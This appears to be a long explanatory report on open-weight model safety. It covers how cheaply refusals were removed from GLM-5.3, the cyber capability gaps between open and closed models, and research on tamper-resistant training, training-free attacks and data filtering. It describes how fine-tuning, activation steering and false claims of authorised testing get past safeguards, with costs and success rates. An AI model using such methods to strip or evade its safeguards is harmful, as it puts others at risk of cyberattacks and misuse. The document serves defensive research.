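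The removal took about 2,200 chip-hours, or roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. That is more than the Llama removals cost, but GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, over ten times as many as the larger Llama models. In the cost test, *C* is still very low, even before anyone shares the altered copy.

Running the model is a bigger obstacle. At one byte per weight, it takes up 753 gigabytes, so it needs at least six of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. A criminal can rent these by the hour or have somebody else run the model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe expects a black market in access to open models, like the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords.

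Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor and Anthropic doesn't release its own weights. Anthropic's statement that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" is too strong for someone who asks the unaltered model to help with a crime. It seems about right for anyone who can spend a few thousand dollars altering the model, or who downloads a copy that someone else has altered.

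Evaluators that don't sell models agree that GLM-5.3 has real cyberattack capabilities. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double the previous model's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

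### Refusals that nobody tries to remove

Most people who use an open-weight model probably never alter it. Many use it through an app or a hosting company rather than downloading it. For them, refusal training works roughly as its designers intended. It can stop a teenager, or an adult acting on impulse, who would not go looking for an altered copy. It also gives a small company a tolerable starting point for a product. There is no estimate of how much harm this prevents, because nobody can count the people who gave up after a refusal.

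Some trained behaviour protects the user, who then has no reason to remove it. If a model reads someone's e-mail and acts on it, an attacker can hide instructions in a message to try to take over the model. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. Against automated attacks that adapted to the model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models, but not as long as the American hosted ones. In the cost test, *V* is negative here because removing the protection would only expose the user, so the protection doesn't need to be hard to remove.

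### Four to seven months behind

People blocked by a safeguard on a hosted model can download an open-weight model instead. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the cyber capability of the best open models four to seven months behind that of the best closed ones, whose weights stay private. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

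The estimate rests on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The simulated network also had no defenders working against the model.

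Consistent with this, CAISI later put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models. But a model only months behind can still do far worse on the hardest tasks. When the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot, it did not run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks.

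When Anthropic's Fable 5 launched, its filters sent cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Three months later, a user could probably have got more help with those requests from GLM-5.3, which is free to download. On attacking Chrome's script engine, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for the unrestricted Mythos 5. On reproducing known software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, about the same as Mythos 5's 83.8%. Different companies ran these tests, so small differences mean little.

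Hosted filters therefore only delay access to new capabilities. Closed models keep improving too, so at any time the filters cover roughly the latest four to seven months of progress, and older capabilities are available without them. Defenders can use this delay. For example, partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software while the model they used was closed to the public. Saxe objects that most defenders were excluded from this work while attackers got near-equivalent open models.

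Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from criminals an unwinnable battle. He argues that governments should put less effort into mandating strong safeguards and more into securing their own and companies' systems. His best example is a hacker of modest skill who used two hosted models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies without needing an open-weight model. He told the models that he was testing security with permission. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus flagged nine violations of its usage policy and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Anthropic's current filters are much stricter.

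Uren seems right about routine hacking, for which old models are already good enough. His argument is weaker for the hardest attacks, where a few months' lead still makes a large difference, as the Kimi K3 result suggests.

### The case for publishing weights

If refusals can be removed this cheaply, a developer that publishes a capable model is in effect publishing it without them. Supporters of open weights mostly accept this and argue that the benefits justify publishing anyway.

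Open weights benefit research, because scientists often need them to study how a model works internally or to test new safeguards. AISI's transparency team relies on them, and the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let outside researchers study the safety of a model close to the best of its time. Open weights also benefit privacy. A hospital can run an open model in its own building and send nothing to the developer, without the sealed hardware that a closed model would require.

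Defenders have also needed open models when hosted ones refused. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate, because its questions about the break-in had triggered the safeguards on hosted American models.

Customers who hold the weights also don't depend on the seller. Nobody can withdraw their model, raise its price or quietly change it, whereas Fable's users lost access for 19 days. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. The Journal of Democracy essay *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents them as a tool for activists against authoritarian governments.

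The main reply is that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later if withholding them proves overcautious, but cannot recall the copies if publishing them proves to be a mistake. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities.

Some experts compare open-weight models to open-source software such as Linux, where a large community finds and repairs flaws. The comparison works for flaws that hurt the user, such as vulnerability to hijacking, because users will install the repair. It doesn't work for refusals, because an attacker with an old copy of a model that answers everything has no reason to install a new one that refuses some requests.

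A better answer is that a single release adds little risk when an equally capable model is already public. This was plausible for many releases in 2023 and 2024, but it is hard to argue for GLM-5.3, which CAISI called the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. The argument is also uncomfortable for governments, because restrictions in one country leave other countries' models available. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable open models are Chinese and wants the United States to develop safer ones. That would help companies looking for a trustworthy model to build on, but an attacker could keep using GLM-5.3.

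Many experts favour staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible as evidence of its safety accumulates. Z.ai's two-week delay was a short version of this. A delay of several months would give defenders more time to fix the vulnerabilities the model can find, and would let the developer try methods meant to keep safeguards working after the model is modified. The developer would also lose most of its lead over other open models, since a rival could publish first.

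## Training models to resist modification, from 2024

A developer that holds back a model's weights for a few months can spend some of that time making the safeguards harder to train away. Refusal training adjusts how the published model behaves, while training for tamper resistance also tries to control how it will behave after someone else fine-tunes it. Before release, the developer simulates these fine-tuning attacks many times and adjusts the weights to keep them from removing the safeguards.

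*Self-Destructing Models* tried this on a tiny language model that classified short biographies. The researchers wanted the model to recognise people's professions but resist being adapted to guess their gender. During training, they simulated attacks of as few as 16 steps. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights based on a batch of examples. An attacker who then trained the model to guess gender for up to 1,000 steps did about as well as if they had started from random weights.

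### How TAR works

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to Llama 3 8B, a chat model from Meta with eight billion weights. They call their method TAR, for tampering attack resistance.

The first stage of training adds an ordinary safeguard. To block dangerous biology, it trains the model so that hazardous text produces random patterns in its internal activity. The model then does little better than guessing on questions about the subject. Fine-tuning would quickly undo this, so a second stage repeats the following cycle 750 times.

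1. In the inner loop, the developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. The developer measures how well the attack worked, using hazardous text that was not part of the attack.
3. In the outer loop, the developer changes the original model's weights in the direction that would have made the attack less successful.
4. In the same update, the developer trains the original on ordinary text, so that it keeps its general abilities.

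Calculating exactly how a change in the original would alter the copy 64 steps later takes too much computation when a model has billions of weights. TAR instead approximates the attack as a fixed shift from the original weights to the copy's weights. It works out what correction the copy needs and applies it to the original.

As a formula, TAR looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

*λ*₁ × E[*L*₁(attack(*θ*), *D*₁)] + *λ*₂ × *L*₂(*θ*, *D*₂).

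- attack(*θ*) is the set of weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many simulated attacks.
- *L*₁ is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attack has failed. *D*₁ is the hazardous text used to measure it.
- *L*₂ is low when the model still handles ordinary text well, and *D*₂ is a sample of such text. It adds the usual error in predicting the next word to the squared distance between the model's internal activity now and before this stage.
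- *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much each part counts. For biology they were 4 and 1.

The choice of *L*₁ turned out to matter a lot. An obvious choice is to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this only raised the error at the start of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. They rewarded entropy instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next words:

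entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

The entropy is 2 bits when four possible words each have a 25% probability, and about 0.24 bits when one has 97% and the others have 1% each. A model with maximum entropy after the attack guesses at random, so the attacker has gained nothing.

### Results against guessing

The main test was WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work but leave out the dangerous details. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The post-attack scores in this table are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 in each of the other subjects. Most of the attacks ran for 500 steps.

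| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Best earlier method, after attack | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| TAR, before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, after attack | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| General knowledge, unprotected | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge, with TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

TAR kept the average score close to random guessing, which no earlier method did. It also lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer to accept when its competitors don't use such safeguards.

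The averages overstate TAR's protection, because an attacker would use whichever attack works best. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the score at 30% or below, but six raised it above 50%, and one of those reached 68%, almost as high as the unprotected model's score.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against models trained with TAR and 72.5% of the time against models with ordinary refusal training.

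Honest users could still fine-tune the protected model. Training it on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that users whose data happens to contain the blocked material could end up with a poor model.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning steps, and reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, they claimed resistance to only hundreds of steps.

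An appendix to the later version explains the change. Fine-tuning software shuffles the training examples, and their order affects the result. The software used a default random seed instead of the ones the researchers had set, so the test attacks repeated orders already used in the rehearsals. After correcting this, the researchers ran a 1,000-step attack five times with different orders. The defence held for about 500 steps each time, but after that the results varied.

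The researchers also found a lot of hazardous material in the ordinary text used to preserve the model's abilities. This had left the first model vulnerable to people who rephrased their questions, so the researchers cleaned the data and trained new models. A new model trained against attacks of 64 steps still withstood many attacks about eight times as long.

### Noise, traps and self-destruction

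A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns the text into new lists of numbers called representations. Refusal training leaves most of the harmful information in these representations and teaches the model to avoid using it. *Representation Noising* (2024) describes a defence, RepNoise, that trains the model to turn harmful text into something close to random noise in every layer, so that later training has less harmful information to recover. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the defence loses almost all its effect if the developer leaves the lower layers unchanged, but leaving the upper layers unchanged makes hardly any difference.

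Representation rerouting, or circuit breaking, pushes a model's representations of harmful requests away from their original direction. It defends well against jailbreaks but poorly against fine-tuning. In the TAR tests, jailbreaks succeeded against it 84.8% of the time after tampering, more often than against ordinary refusal training.

A third approach lets the attacker change the model but tries to make the result useless. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents a method called SEAM. Fine-tuning calculates a gradient, which is the direction to move the weights to reduce the error on a set of examples. SEAM trains the model so that the gradient for harmful examples points the opposite way from the gradient for harmless ones. Every step that improves the model's harmful answers then makes its general ability worse. SEAM also moves the model further from harmful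 answers in advance, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model's general ability.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the model stayed nearly harmless under light attacks and collapsed under heavy ones. But an attacker who ruins a copy of a model can start again from the original file, whereas a chip in an exported weapon that destroys itself when examined cannot be recovered.

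### Running the same attack five times

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the published tests of TAR and RepNoise on the defenders' released models. At first they used the defenders' software and changed only the random order of the training examples. They ran each attack five times.

For each of three attacks on TAR, the most successful run raised the biology score above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. At two of the three settings that Qi and colleagues tried, the most successful run made the model about as harmful as an unprotected one. For both methods, the published figures were within the range of the new results, so the original researchers had reported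 their results accurately but had not seen how much those results could vary between runs.

This variation favours the attacker, who can keep the best run and delete the others. If an attack works 30% of the time, someone who tries it five times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

If attempts are cheap, a defence that usually holds is therefore not much better than one that never does.

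Other small changes also affected the results. Attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used training program. The first TAR model scored about 25% on biology questions in the standard exam format, but above 45%, without any fine-tuning, when they used the model's own chat format and read its full answers. The corrected TAR model no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

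The most damaging result came from training on harmless data. The RepNoise model largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions after fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples. The TAR model largely regained its hazardous knowledge when the researchers trained it on text chosen to preserve its ordinary abilities. That text can't have taught the model the blocked material, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

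Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works mainly by making an attacker's training unstable in its first few steps, which damages the model before the attack can succeed. When they kept the training stable, the defence mostly failed. The attacks in the original tests had apparently failed because of this instability, which a more careful engineer would have fixed.

They recommend that developers claim less and state exactly which attacks a defence covers. Their example is the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that an expert with a limited set of common tools needs more than 15 minutes to get in.

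### TamperBench

Researchers who build a defence usually also choose the attacks used to test it. Casper and colleagues found in their review that, as a result, developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps when outside testers could confirm only several hundred.

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test, and applied it to 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. They used nine kinds of tampering: two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one altered its internal activity without changing its weights. For each model and kind of tampering, a program tried 40 combinations of settings.

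They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. They kept the most harmful result from each search, but only if the model had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test. Without that condition, a model that agreed to every request but was too broken to carry any of them out would count as dangerous.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 after their worst attacks. Unprotected models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered its model's worst result from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also lowered the model's score on the general test, before any attack, from 0.45 to 0.18. Questions on this test have up to ten options, so guessing scores about 0.10, and TAR had removed most of the model's advantage over guessing.

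Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, and none of the defences withstood the full set of attacks. TAR reduced the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. In a February 2026 abstract, they had named a method called Triplet as a leading defence, but they dropped that conclusion from the version for the KDD conference in August.

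The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. Tuning the default settings of a defence called Booster lowered one model's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. A reduction as large as the first would help a company whose training data contains a few unnoticed harmful examples.

Most of the tested models were small, with eight billion weights or fewer. A few trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights showed no sign that size helps, and the 70-billion-weight model reached 0.93. The tests covered only defences that make a model refuse, and did not include models that lack the knowledge because their developers filtered the training data.

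### Tampering without training

Most of these defences assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. Two studies presented at the ICML conference in 2026 dropped that assumption.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three open models, including a small Llama with a self-destructive safeguard. One family of attacks evaded the safeguards by manipulating the text the model received. The other removed them without any training, by suppressing refusals in the model's internal activity. Both produced many more harmful answers and required far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

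*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that a similar pair of attacks raised the success rate against protected models from under 10% to between 16% and 97% on three sets of harmful requests. A longer version of the study, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), explains that these defences suppress harmful behaviour but do not remove the knowledge the model gained in pretraining.

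The problem is clearest for self-destructive defences such as SEAM. They take effect only when someone trains the model on harmful examples, so an attacker who does no training never triggers them.

The longer study also proposes including one of the new attacks in the rehearsals, which reduced the success of both that attack and fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues had patched TAR in the same way. When they added a two-stage attack to the training, the biology score after that attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. Such patches help only against attacks that the developer thinks of before release.

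Developers can at least test models more thoroughly before releasing them. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) proposes testing models by altering their weights and internal activity, as well as by sending them difficult requests. It compares such testing to structural engineering, where designers make a building strong enough for several times its expected load.

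### The tamper resistance integral

A test that measures a model only before and after an attack misses how long the defence lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore test the model every 100 steps during the attack. They define safety *S*(*t*) as the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong after *t* steps, and capability *C*(*t*) as its average score on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under the product of the two over an attack of *T* steps:

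TRI = ∫₀ᵀ *S*(*t*) × *C*(*t*) d*t*.

The safety and capability scores are multiplied because a model should be both safe and capable. A model that is only one of these gets a low score.

In a hypothetical example, three models are each attacked for 300 steps. Model A's safeguards hold for a while, model B's fail immediately, and model C becomes unusable.

| Steps | A: *S* × *C* | B: *S* × *C* | C: *S* × *C* |
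|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 |

To estimate the area, average the products at the two ends of each interval and multiply by 100 steps. For A, this gives

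100 × (0.42 + 0.39 + 0.27) = 108.

B gets 66 and C gets 58.5. Dividing by the 300 steps gives 0.36 for A, 0.22 for B and about 0.20 for C. Dahlgren and Muhamed evidently also divide by the number of steps, since all their scores are below 1. A and B start and finish at the same values, so only the integral, and not a comparison of endpoints, can distinguish them.

The example also shows that the integral undervalues self-destructive defences. C comes last even though its attacker ended up with a useless model, which is the purpose of such a defence. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a model's collapse after an attack is acceptable, because the attacker is then responsible for keeping it useful. The integral is still a fair measure of defences that aim to keep the model working.

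Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked 11 models. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, and a Llama 3 model with TAR came last with 0.145. The TAR model's average safety was 0.917, which means it answered about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Guessing would score 25%, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers. Its average capability was 0.144. Its low rank is therefore partly due to the metric's bias against models that collapse, but TamperBench found that the TAR model had lost much of its ability before anyone attacked it.

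Small differences in the ranking mean little. The best of the three defended Llama models scored 0.321 and an undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316, a gap of 0.005. Changing the number of examples per step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times that gap.

### What a defence could guarantee

Anyone with enough computing power and data can ignore the published weights and train a new model from random ones. No safeguard in the weights can make a capability more expensive than that. *Self-Destructing Models* turns this ceiling into a target. For a chosen level of harmful skill, the published model saves an attacker

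saving = cost from random weights − cost from the published weights.

A perfect defence would reduce the saving to zero, so the attacker would have no reason to prefer the published model.

A general chat model probably cannot be both useful and hard to teach harmful tasks. If it reads English, writes programs and knows ordinary chemistry, anyone who wants to teach it dangerous chemistry has a large head start. Removing that head start would mean removing much of what honest customers want. The biography demonstration avoided this difficulty because it involved one narrow harmful task and one narrow useful one.

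Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, studied how far a defence can slow an attacker down. Under assumptions that favour the attacker, an efficient training method is guaranteed to succeed after about

*k* = √(2*L* × *d*² / *ε*) − 1

steps. Here *d* is the distance from the published weights to the ones the attacker wants, *ε* is the error the attacker will tolerate, and *L* measures how sharply the error curves as the weights change. A defender can do little about *d*, because useful fine-tuned weights are usually close to the original ones. That leaves *L*. Since *k* grows with the square root of *L*, making an attack 1,000 times as long requires a million times the curvature.

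Rosati and colleagues found a way to raise the curvature without changing the model's answers. For example, a model that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b* gives the same result for *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 as for *a* = 1,000 and *b* = 0.001. But in the second version, a tiny change in *b* changes the output 1,000 times as much, so anyone training the model has to change the weights very slowly to avoid ruining it. Their method, SpecDef, does something similar to selected layers of a real model, and takes less than 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion weights.

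Rosati and colleagues proved that this defence slows ordinary training, but that an attacker who knows enough about it can restore the original speed, though the model becomes proportionally larger. The result applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, so better engineering within that class won't solve the problem. They still think such methods are useful against accidental damage, but conclude that researchers need a defence that works in some other way against determined attackers.

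### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders reply that they never promised permanent protection. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, but value it for raising the initial cost of an attack. They assume that no attacker will spend a significant fraction of what it cost to pretrain the model, since the attacker could then train a new one. It is reasonable to expect a defence to withstand attacks that cost less than that, and one can test how close current defences come to doing so.

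Rosati and colleagues retested several defences by retraining protected models on hazardous biology at five settings. At the gentlest setting, TAR still worked after 510 training steps. At the other four, it failed after an average of 66 to 126 steps. A method that removes knowledge without special protection against tampering failed after 20 to 33 steps at those settings, so the attack took roughly three times as long against TAR.

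That is a small gain compared with the cost of training a model. Meta reported that Llama 3 8B took about 1.3 million chip-hours to train, which at $2 an hour comes to $2.6 million. Suppose an attacker is as thorough as TamperBench and tries 40 settings for each of nine kinds of tampering, at $50 a run. That is a generous price, given Casper and colleagues' estimate of tens of dollars for an attack of thousands of steps. The whole search costs

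40 × 9 × $50 = $18,000,

or about 0.7% of the cost of training the model. A defence would have to make the search more than 140 times as expensive before the attacker did better by starting from scratch.

The gap is wider for large models. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a model of similar size, cost about $5.6 million, nearly 1,300 times as much. Even if a defence had made the removal 100 times as expensive, the removal would have cost less than a tenth as much as that training run.

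Defences that make modification only somewhat harder can still stop people who work alone and have little skill or money, until someone more capable publishes an altered copy. Attackers can also switch to a similar model without the defence, so tamper resistance would make dangerous capabilities much harder to obtain only if it were standard among the best open-weight models. A developer that adopts TAR today would give up some of its model's general ability, while its competitors would not.

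## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model before release, from 2025

TAR is meant to stop attackers from recovering knowledge that is still in the weights. A developer can instead leave the knowledge out of the training data, so that the weights never contain it. India's Cray was restricted in a similar way, because it was sold with one processor instead of two. Customers can't unlock something that was left out, but they may still be able to add it.

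### How Deep Ignorance filtered the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the text. For the others, they first used a two-stage filter to remove documents related to biological threats.

1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 papers on risky areas of biology. A simple program then searched the training text for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them passed without further checks, which was true of about 92%.
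2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, examined the rest and decided which ones to remove.

The strictest version removed every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase that used more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase, which cut the share removed there to 5%.

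Filtering took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 2,900 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

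Measuring what the models didn't know was harder. The usual test is the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice set that researchers also used to test TAR. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, and the unfiltered model scored only a little over 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a format in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing in that format, and somewhat better on the multiple-choice questions.

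### Ten thousand steps of hostile fine-tuning

The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the papers that had supplied the list of terms. The longest attacks ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted these attacks much better than models protected by circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier methods.

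Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats. This is an advantage over TAR, because the knowledge TAR blocked came back when Qi and colleagues trained the model on ordinary text. So a company that adapts a filtered model for customer service won't accidentally restore what the developer left out.

O'Brien and colleagues also added false information about biological threats to the training data, expecting this to make the models harder to teach. It didn't help much, and often raised the models' scores. The false documents may have familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary, which helps in a multiple-choice test.

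The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run takes about ten hours on a single H200 chip and costs $50. They also treat 10,000 steps as roughly enough to restore the lost knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say their models withstood an attack of that length. Either way, an attacker could afford to train for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand.

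### Supplying what is missing

A user can also give a filtered model the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. This evades the safeguard rather than removing it, since the weights stay as the developer published them. A model with a search tool could find the text without the user supplying it.

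Circuit breaking helped here because it interfered with the model's use of the summary as well as its memory. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the summary attached. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is a good answer for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a capable model that can read hundreds of papers and work out how they fit together.

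An attacker who wants to train the knowledge into the weights needs suitable text, and getting it may be the main obstacle. Creating WMDP's questions and training documents cost over $200,000, and those are deliberately less dangerous than the material an attacker would want. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a good training set could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. In the cost test, most of *C* would then be the cost of data, and little of it computing. However, once somebody has assembled the data, others can copy it or download the retrained model.

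In some fields, the data is already freely available. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chat models learn from sentences. Biologists use them, for example, to predict the effects of mutations. The developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, excluded many viral sequences from the training data as a precaution.

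Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this precaution by filtering viral proteins out of the training data for models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. The largest filtered model was clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but just as good with other proteins. Fine-tuning on the excluded sequences then restored the lost performance. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 chip-hours and cost $47 to $79. The sequences came from a standard public database, so an attacker would not have to pay experts to write anything.

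### Finer filters and larger models

If a gardening document contains one paragraph on poisons, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that paragraph or discard the entire document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They removed medical content as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

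Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. With whole-document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the computing.

That figure measures how little medicine the model learned, not how hard it is to teach the model medicine afterwards. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured that difficulty by fine-tuning filtered models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The models compared had about a billion weights.

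| Method | Tokens of medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 100,000 |
| The same, plus unlearning after training | 150,000 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 230,000 |
| DETER | 2,090,000 |

A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel. *Deep Ignorance* found that far more text was needed, but the two studies measured different things. A model can learn to imitate the style and common vocabulary of medical papers long before it can pass an exam on rare facts. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also smaller.

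The paper's own method, DETER, leaves the removed documents out of ordinary training, but after every 50 ordinary steps it takes one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of them, changing the weights to make the text harder to predict. Its advantage over ordinary filtering grew from 3 times at 113 million weights to 20 times at a billion. But on medical exam questions, its lead over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attacks. Two million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model was trained on.

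### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer that also wanted to serve those researchers would have to train a second model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues propose training one model with parts that the developer can remove.

A method called GRAM adds several small modules beside the main part of each layer. Most of the training text updates the main part. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module is switched on and always learns from it, while the main part learns from it only some of the time. As a result, much of what the model learns about virology is stored in the module. The developer can delete the module before release, or leave it in for a vetted laboratory.

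Roland and colleagues tried this with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Each module can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model. Across models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module removed about as much knowledge as filtering the data would have. When the researchers labelled only part of the sensitive text, GRAM removed far more than filtering did, which matters because no developer can label everything correctly.

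This would suit a company that wants separate editions for the public and for trusted customers, as Anthropic has with Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's public edition depends on filters that run on its own servers, whereas a model without the module could be published. The developer would have to guard the module, since anyone who stole it could presumably reattach it to the public model.

The tests of GRAM assumed a weak attacker who had about half a million tokens for fine-tuning. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover at least some of the knowledge.

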